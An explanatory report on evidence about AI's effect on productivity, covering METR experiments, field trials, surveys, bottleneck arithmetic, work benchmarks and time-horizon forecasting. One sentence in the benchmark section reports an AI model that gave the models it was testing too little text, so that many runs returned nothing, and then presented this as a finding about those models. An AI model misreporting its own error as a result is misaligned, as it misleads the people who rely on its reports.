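Nobody knows how large the bias was. A blogger writing as TFD reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a gain of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the suitable tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce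 a high number, but 20% isn't an upper limit, because AI may have helped far more with the missing tasks than with any that METR recorded.

Task times were also hard to measure in the second study. Programmers who use agents often start one on a task and work on something else while it runs, and some run several at once, so it is unclear how many hours to count toward each task. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence for how much AI's effect had grown. Based on conversations with participants, though, it thought the tools probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before.

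METR changed the design for its latest attempt. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

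Participants in the pilot could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But this design measures only the advantage of one model over another. To know how much faster people are with Fable 5 than without AI, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps. The task also suits AI well, because a computer can time the script after every change and immediately show whether it helped.

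A speed-up measured in this way can also come from a small improvement. Once the easy gains are gone, people can match someone else's result in half the time without producing twice as much. Suppose people with the older model get the script's running time down to 40 minutes after 4.4 hours of work, and to 38 minutes after eight. If people with the newer model reach 38 minutes after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, but their script takes only two minutes less to run than the other group's did at that point.

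### A natural experiment with the same model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days, creating a natural experiment. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test that uses real software problems. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on the code-hosting site GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 programmers who had never used the model.

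Hua measured the share of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, that the project accepted within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the increase could be chance. Hua also studied programmers who moved to a newer Claude model at other times in 2026. Over five such upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points, which could also be chance.

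The merge rate was a poor measure of any gain. Fable 5 users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who merged the change had also written it 95% of the time, so acceptance mostly meant that programmers were satisfied with their own work.

The number of merged pull requests per week is more informative. After an upgrade, it rose by 2.4% relative to programmers who did not switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That makes a jump of much more than 10% from a single upgrade unlikely, at least in the first week. This result does not contradict METR's 1.8x, since the pilot compared models further apart and chose a task on which AI can do most of the work. Programmers with a better model may also attempt larger changes rather than more of them, which a count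 of pull requests would miss. Hua's title somewhat overstates what these data can support, but they are hard to reconcile with the expectation that each new model will raise a programmer's weekly output by half.

### Experiments inside companies

Employers can run larger experiments than METR can. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 programmers in three field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, where some were randomly given an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Weekly pull requests rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft but by only 8% or 9% at Accenture.

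*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior programmers made most of the gains in these trials, while senior programmers who already knew their code sped up little or not at all. That removes much of the apparent conflict with METR's first study, whose participants were all senior programmers working on code they knew. In the laboratory experiment, by contrast, programmers finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the text on which the AI trained.

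Acemoglu's figure of 14% for customer service staff comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who already had it with colleagues who were still waiting. They counted how many customers' problems each person resolved per hour. As in programming, AI helped the less experienced staff most. Customer support suits this kind of study because the problems are short and numerous, whereas two programming tasks may have almost nothing in common.

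Those experiments tested assistants that suggest code or replies. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the largest study so far of agents that carry out whole tasks. The three researchers, who all work at Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers after it began offering two such agents widely in January 2026. Engineers who adopted one merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Most already had an AI assistant in their code editor, so the 24% is on top of any gain from that assistant.

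Microsoft did not assign the agents at random. Engineers who had been merging the most code were more likely to try one and to keep using it. If more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager were using the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it more than tripled. Adopters were therefore busier to begin with, and their teams may have been changing in other ways. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had to estimate what adopters would have done without the agents, which is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

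A count of merged code also leaves out the work of checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 programmers from Faros AI. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so it benefits from drawing attention to such problems. Still, an experiment that counts only the code each programmer produces would miss the added review time, bugs and incidents.

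### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI makes people much more productive, we might expect employers to pay them more or need fewer hours from them. Denmark is a good place to test this because researchers can link surveys to official records for every worker. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. The researchers compared how earnings and hours changed after the launch of ChatGPT for chatbot users and similar non-users.

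Two years after the launch, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and for people who reported large productivity gains. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

This is much better evidence about pay than about productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard had no figures for firms' revenue after 2022, so they could not measure output per hour. Workers usually spend the time they save with a chatbot on other work, according to 85% of users. Their hours then stay the same while output may rise, and the employer may keep most of the benefit. If AI raised output by 5% and a third of that reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by about 1.7%, too little for the study to detect. The result counts against large, immediate effects, since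 most Danes in these occupations negotiate their pay every year.

Work was changing more than pay. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot on the job even where employers did nothing to promote them. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided a company chatbot and training, 93% had used one, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces with active policies had taken on new kinds of tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere.

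Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people get jobs they would otherwise lack the expertise for. But ambitious people may be quicker to try new tools and to look for better jobs, and moving to a better-paid job raises earnings with or without AI.

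American research has found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Adopting chatbots therefore probably did not cause the decline in Denmark up to the end of 2024. Their comparison would miss an effect that hit all firms alike, such as if employers without chatbots had also stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon.

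### What executives report and expect

Executives can see their own firms' sales and payrolls, which Humlum and Vestergaard could only partly observe. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The respondents belong to standing panels, most of which are run by central banks. The American and British panels verify respondents' identities and do not pay them, which avoids a common problem with paid online surveys, where many supposed executives are impostors.

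About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity at their firm over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which suggests why a firm can adopt it without noticing much. This survey counts a firm as a user if it uses any form of AI, and adoption rates vary enormously with how the question is asked. A US Census Bureau survey, for example, put use at 18% of American businesses in December 2025.

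Productivity may still have risen modestly on average, even though 89% of firms reported no effect. If the remaining 11% had all become 5% more productive, the average gain would be about half a percent over three years. Executives may also be unable to distinguish a 1% gain from normal fluctuations in business. And because the survey defined productivity as sales per employee, it misses gains that firms pass on to customers as lower prices. Other revenue-based statistics can miss these gains too.

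The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. They expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. American executives expect a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, or about three quarters of a point a year, which is about half of what Goldman Sachs expects once AI is widely adopted but many times Acemoglu's estimate.

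*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, also found mixed expectations about jobs. It found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. The paper also reported that skilled technical jobs were already replacing routine clerical ones. Executives know their own firms well but have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, so their forecasts for the next three years are weaker evidence than their reports on the past three.

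### Why people report larger gains than researchers measure

Individual workers tend to report much larger effects from AI than executives do, but saving time doesn't always increase output. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours a week. If she still works 40 hours, she can do what used to take her 47, a gain of 17.5%. But if she spends the saved hours thinking of more hypotheses than her laboratory can test, she can truthfully report saving time even though she finishes no more research.

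METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording.

Gains in speed and value differ largely because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of her week on analysis without AI, and two hours having AI build an interactive chart that would have taken her 30 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 68 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 1.7x. But she would never have spent 30 hours on the chart. If it is worth as much to her project as four hours of analysis, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of analysis to 42, or by 5%. Her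 speed on the tasks she would have done anyway hasn't changed. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value because the three can differ widely.

People also misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. In METR's first study, programmers' estimates of AI's effect differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just spent months recording their hours. Seven respondents to the later survey claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic than the others or may have overcorrected.

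Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and those who are keen on AI were probably more likely to respond. METR's second experiment had the opposite bias, because enthusiasts were reluctant to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. The true figure could be far from both estimates.

Self-reports don't always favour AI. In a Boston Consulting Group survey reported in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but self-reported productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more. Those workers described brain fog and more small mistakes. People can also overlook benefits that save no time, such as a better-tested program, and timing their tasks would miss these benefits too.

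Some of the gap between surveys and experiments exists because they were done at different times. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools could do much more. Respondents to METR's own survey put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. The 1.3x figure is still well above anything METR measured in the spring of 2025, although it comes from a different and broader group.

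### How quickly the results go out of date

A careful study of AI can be out of date by the time it is published. Humlum and Vestergaard published the latest version of their study in March 2026, but its records end in December 2024, before agents were in common use. METR published its first study only weeks after testing ended in June 2025, but the programmers who later returned seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it within about half a year.

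The models change faster than researchers can recruit people to test them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (the interval is 5 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. By November, Opus 4.6 was the slow model in METR's pilot.

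Older results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about what AI adds now. Better models should make the 19% slowdown less relevant with each release, and probably also the finding that AI does little for experts. But the 14% and 26% gains came from comparing AI with no AI, and few programmers now work without it. An employer whose staff already use last year's tools would learn more from an estimate of what the next model adds, which Hua and METR's pilot tried to measure.

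People's mistakes about their own productivity will likely outlast any estimate of the gain, because they don't depend on a particular model. As agents take over longer tasks, people will have fewer recent memories of doing such work by hand, so their guesses about how long it would have taken may well get worse. The bias in the experiments will probably grow too, because programmers will have more reason to refuse to work without AI as it improves.

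## Why can AI abilities grow faster than productivity?

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's AI took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, into a form that a computer can check. Yet US output per hour has grown at close to its long-run average rate. AI's abilities can grow faster than productivity for several reasons. Work that AI can't do may hold back the work it can, and firms may need years to reorganise. Tests may be tidier than the jobs they imitate, and laws or caution may prevent AI from being used for tasks it could already handle. Better AI would remove some of these obstacles but make at least one worse.

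### Bottlenecks inside a job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much faster a computation runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to a job. If a share *p* of the working time becomes *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a programmer spends 30% of her time writing code and the rest on design, testing, reviews and meetings. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 3% of her old week instead of 30%. Everything else still takes 70%, so she does the same work in 73% of the time, or only about 1.37 times as fast. If coding took no time, she would work 1.43 times as fast.

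| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.37x | 1.43x |
| 60% | 1.43x | 2.17x | 2.5x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 5.3x | 10x |
| 99% | 1.98x | 9.2x | 100x |

Once AI does a task ten times as fast, more speed on that task adds little unless the task makes up nearly all of the job. Helping with more kinds of task adds much more. Amdahl's law therefore predicts modest productivity gains while AI can do only parts of a job, then steep gains if it takes over the last few parts.

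Most jobs seem to combine skills that AI can automate with skills that it makes more useful. Hazan cites a Burning Glass Institute analysis of American job advertisements, which found both kinds largely in the same occupations. Workers also have to know which tasks to give to AI. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those using GPT-4 did suitable tasks 25% faster than unaided colleagues, but were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer on work beyond the model's abilities.

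AI also creates work that the formula leaves out, because someone has to check the results. According to a 2026 study by the software company Workday, also cited by Hazan, people spend 37 to 40% of the time AI saves them on reviewing and correcting its output. The programmer above saves 27% of her week. If she spends 40% of that time checking AI's output, her speed-up falls from 1.37x to 1.19x.

The formula can also underestimate productivity gains because it keeps the mix of work fixed, and some people will do more of whatever AI speeds up.

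### Bottlenecks across the economy

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect for whole economies. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes to play a piece as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory needs far fewer hours of labor to make a shirt. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or musicians would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to shirts. If people keep buying both, a growing share of their spending goes to the industries that improve slowly.

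In a hypothetical economy, people at first spend half their money on office services and half on care, and they always want equal amounts of the two. Over ten years, AI makes office services ten times as productive, while care doesn't change. Providing one unit of each used to take two hours of work and now takes 1.1, so output per hour rises by 82%, or about 6% a year. Office services fall to 9% of spending. If AI makes them ten times as productive again over the next decade, the time needed falls only from 1.1 hours to 1.01. Output per hour then rises by 9%, or less than 1% a year, although AI has improved as much as it did in the first decade.

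Farming went through something like this. Around 1900, about four in ten American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, and the country grows far more food. But farming has become such a small part of GDP that doubling its productivity again would barely change national productivity.

How much AI raises overall productivity depends on how much more of a product people want when it becomes cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below one, as in the care example, a product's share of spending falls along with its price. When it is above one, the share rises, and the fast-improving industry speeds up growth in the whole economy. The elasticity is clearly below one for food. It was above one for computing for much of the late twentieth century, when firms spent more of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper. Nobody knows yet whether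 cognitive work will follow the pattern of food or computing as it becomes cheaper, and this uncertainty produced much of the range in Anthropic's revised productivity estimate.

Baumol's mechanism is a poor explanation for what has happened so far. In the example, there is a boom in the first decade, and the slow sector dominates only afterwards. If productivity has hardly responded to AI yet, the reasons are more likely to be inside firms.

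### Firms that have not reorganised

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now known as Solow's paradox. Personal computers had been spreading through offices since the late 1970s, but American productivity did not surge until about 1995. One explanation is that computers were still a small share of what businesses had invested in. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that they made up only about 2% of business capital, so even excellent returns on them would have added little to national growth.

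The economic historian Paul David proposed a different explanation in 1990, when he compared computers to electric motors. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies his comparison to AI. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the shaft. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but brought few other gains.

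The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order the work was done and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually meant a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to abandon it. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only about half in 1920. Manufacturing productivity began to rise rapidly in the 1920s.

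An insurer that uses AI to draft letters but still sends each one through the same four approvals is like a factory that installed a large electric motor to turn its old drive shaft. If David's account of electrification fits AI, the largest gains should appear late, and in new or thoroughly rebuilt firms. In his account, expanding industries that were building new plants electrified first.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson also identified a measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. When a firm rewrites its procedures, cleans up its data and retrains its staff, it is investing, but national statisticians mostly record the cost without counting the asset it creates. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. It moves ten of them onto preparing for AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, even though the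 ten are making something valuable. Later they return to their old jobs, the new procedures make everyone 15% more productive, and output reaches $11.5 million. Having first understated the firm's productivity, the statistics now overstate its improvement by showing a 28% rise from the low point.

Across an economy, the distortion is roughly:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (unmeasured investment as a share of output × its growth rate) + (unmeasured capital's share of income × its growth rate)

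At first, firms increase their hidden investment quickly but have accumulated little capital from it, so official productivity growth is too low. Once the investment levels off and the capital is in use, official growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above its official level.

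The formula limits how much the J-curve can explain, although the J-curve can easily become an excuse for any disappointing figure. To hide one percentage point of TFP growth, unmeasured investment has to rise by about 1% of output, or $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy. It has to rise by another $300 billion each year to keep hiding that growth, so after five years American firms would be spending an extra $1.5 trillion a year on unmeasured reorganisation. That could conceal a sizeable gain for a year or two, but hardly for a decade. Executives in the international survey used AI for an hour and a half a week, which does not suggest that they were rebuilding their companies.

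Hazan also treats the time people spend checking AI's output as part of the transition. But checking doesn't make next year's work easier unless the firm learns from it which output to trust. Most of it is recurring work that will last until AI makes fewer mistakes or firms care less about them.

### Tests are tidier than paid work

Developers have strong reasons to improve whatever a test measures, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Two newer tests try to measure economically useful work directly, and their results differ widely.

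OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI models on 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In 2026 a leading model scored about 83%.

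The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In the first results, in autumn 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In nearly half of the failures, the work was amateurish, and in over a third it was incomplete, such as a video that stopped too early.

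| Date | Best RLI score | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, autumn 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| October 2026 | 21.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The October figure comes from the Scale Labs leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra was just one project behind. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure, which comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others. With 240 projects, chance can easily move a score by three points, but not by twenty.

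Part of the rise came from changes in the testing setup rather than better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by mid-2026 the testers were giving agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise drafts. They had also raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A customer could do the same, so the higher scores are real, but achieving them costs more. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but if every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8% and about $360 at 41.3%, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average.

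GDPval and the RLI both compare AI with a paid professional, so the higher scores on GDPval reflect different work rather than a lower standard. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, with the necessary background provided. Many RLI projects require an agent to use specialist software to produce 3D models, building plans, animation or edited sound. The length of a project matters less than the type of work. Models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer, whereas METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Today's agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

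AI also had difficulty judging the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human verdicts on older models' projects, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that could not have produced it. The automated judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model to catch the mismatch. Employers who hope to save money by having AI check AI's work may run into the same problem.

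Even the RLI is simpler than a real job, because it leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, physical work or results that take months to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do all the work of a profession.

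Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer and older models met the standard for employees, though two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

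Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would still send back work that meets 65% of the requirements. To see why this matters for productivity, suppose a task takes seven hours by hand, checking an AI's version takes an hour and a half, and the worker has to start again if the AI's version isn't good enough.

| AI versions that are good enough | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
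| 2.5% | 8.3 hours | 0.84x |
| 21% | 7.0 hours | 1.0x |
| 48% | 5.1 hours | 1.4x |
| 83% | 2.7 hours | 2.6x |
| 100% | 1.5 hours | 4.7x |

An eightfold improvement, from 2.5% to 21%, only brings the worker to the point where using AI no longer slows her down. The rise from 48% to 83% nearly doubles her speed. The calculation understates AI's benefit, because a failed draft often contains something useful and people soon learn which tasks to do themselves. But it shows how a test score can rise for a long time before output does. One of Epoch's tasks has already passed the threshold. Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

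### Slow adoption, regulation and liability

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, people's first use of those products and the spread of that use through the economy. Each stage has its own pace, and the last depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change.

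Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After such an experience, a hospital wants evidence from real patients, and collecting it takes time even if the software improves quickly. Liability can also slow adoption. If a firm must pay for an AI's mistakes, it will want an employee to approve the output, and that employee's time then limits how much output the firm can use.

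Researchers rated authorising drug refills as a task that a language model could speed up. The rating looks correct, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for this. Anthropic lists legal constraints, the need for particular software and human checking among the reasons why people use AI for less than it could do. Ability still matters, since 97% of the tasks that people bring to Claude are in categories that the researchers had rated feasible.

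The US Census Bureau estimates that 18% of firms use AI, while Hazan puts the figure at 71% for the international survey of executives in early 2026, up from 61% a year before. In December 2025, 35.9% of American workers said they used generative AI. A firm counts as a user whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole company depends on it.

Hours of use are a better guide to productivity than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI had made each of those hours 50% more productive, output per hour across the economy would have been only 0.25 to 1.75% higher. People surely use AI for more hours now, and the gain per hour has probably grown too, so these figures are a lower bound for late 2026.

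If regulation and liability were the main obstacles, lightly regulated industries should be well ahead of the rest. Software fits that prediction, but finance is among the heaviest users of AI despite close supervision. Banks may be using AI mostly for internal work that no regulator has to approve, in which case the rules would limit particular tasks more than whole industries.

### What better AI would change

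Critics of the slow view reply that adopting AI doesn't require new buildings. A company can give all its staff a better model in an afternoon, and many workers start using AI without waiting for permission, as the Danish survey showed. More importantly, an AI that could do a whole job would require much less reorganisation than one that does parts of it. Employers could take it on as they already do remote workers, by giving it an email account, instructions and access to files.

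In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that fitting today's models into a business takes so much tedious work that AI able to act as a remote worker may arrive before most firms have finished. Firms would then skip the stage of using today's models, and the economic gains would come as a sudden jump. If he is right, we should expect modest productivity growth in 2026 even if the jump is close.

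The argument is persuasive for jobs done entirely on a computer, though it understates what employers get when they hire a person. A new employee can ask a colleague why the last supplier was dropped, remembers the answer next year and can lose the job over a serious mistake. An AI needs equivalents of these before it can step into the same job. A firm that added a thousand such workers in a month would also need to decide what they should all do, and could be limited by how much work its managers can supervise.

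As AI improves, the gap between tests and paid work should narrow first, because developers can work directly on reliability and the ability to find missing context. Bottlenecks inside a job would ease slowly and then quickly, as in Amdahl's table. The need to reorganise would also weaken, partly because AI could help redesign procedures and founders could build new firms around AI without waiting for old ones to change. A new software or accounting firm doesn't need the bricks and land that David's factories did.

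The economy-wide bottleneck would get tighter, because as office work becomes cheaper, more of the economy consists of care, construction and other work that AI can't do until robots can do it too. Legislatures, courts and insurers would determine how quickly regulation and liability change. A good safety record would help persuade them, but it takes years to build and a few serious accidents could undo it. Until the rules change, a pharmacy will still need a licensed person to authorise the refill, however well an AI reads the prescription.

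## How do forecasters calculate a date for AGI?

Forecasters choose a measure of AI that has grown steadily, estimate its value today, decide what value would amount to AGI, and calculate when the measure will reach that value. The most widely used measures are the length of task that AI can complete and how much it speeds up programmers. Surveys instead ask people for a date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

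A time horizon measures an AI model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

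METR then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. If one engineer finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR uses the geometric mean, which is four hours, instead of the ordinary average of five.

An AI model attempts the same tasks several times without help, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to them, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

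log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, however long it takes, at a task that takes a person time *t*. Better models have a higher α, and β measures how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% time horizon. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6. If it still holds, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would perform like this:

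| Length of task for a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 2.1 hours | 90% |
| 18 minutes | 98% |

The last row matters because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, as METR (2026) warned in January. An employer who relied on the 27-hour figure to give an AI three days' work could expect it to fail about half the time. METR also cautioned that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

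### The results of November 2026

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

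Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already calculated tenfold yearly growth. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. By November 2026, no slowdown had appeared in METR's figures.

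METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and have no clear signal of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for models of a year ago. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

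The difference probably comes partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check thousands of attempts, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, but these too were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to the kind of work where AI is likely improving fastest.

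### From a time horizon to a date

The calculation is simple once someone has chosen a target:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

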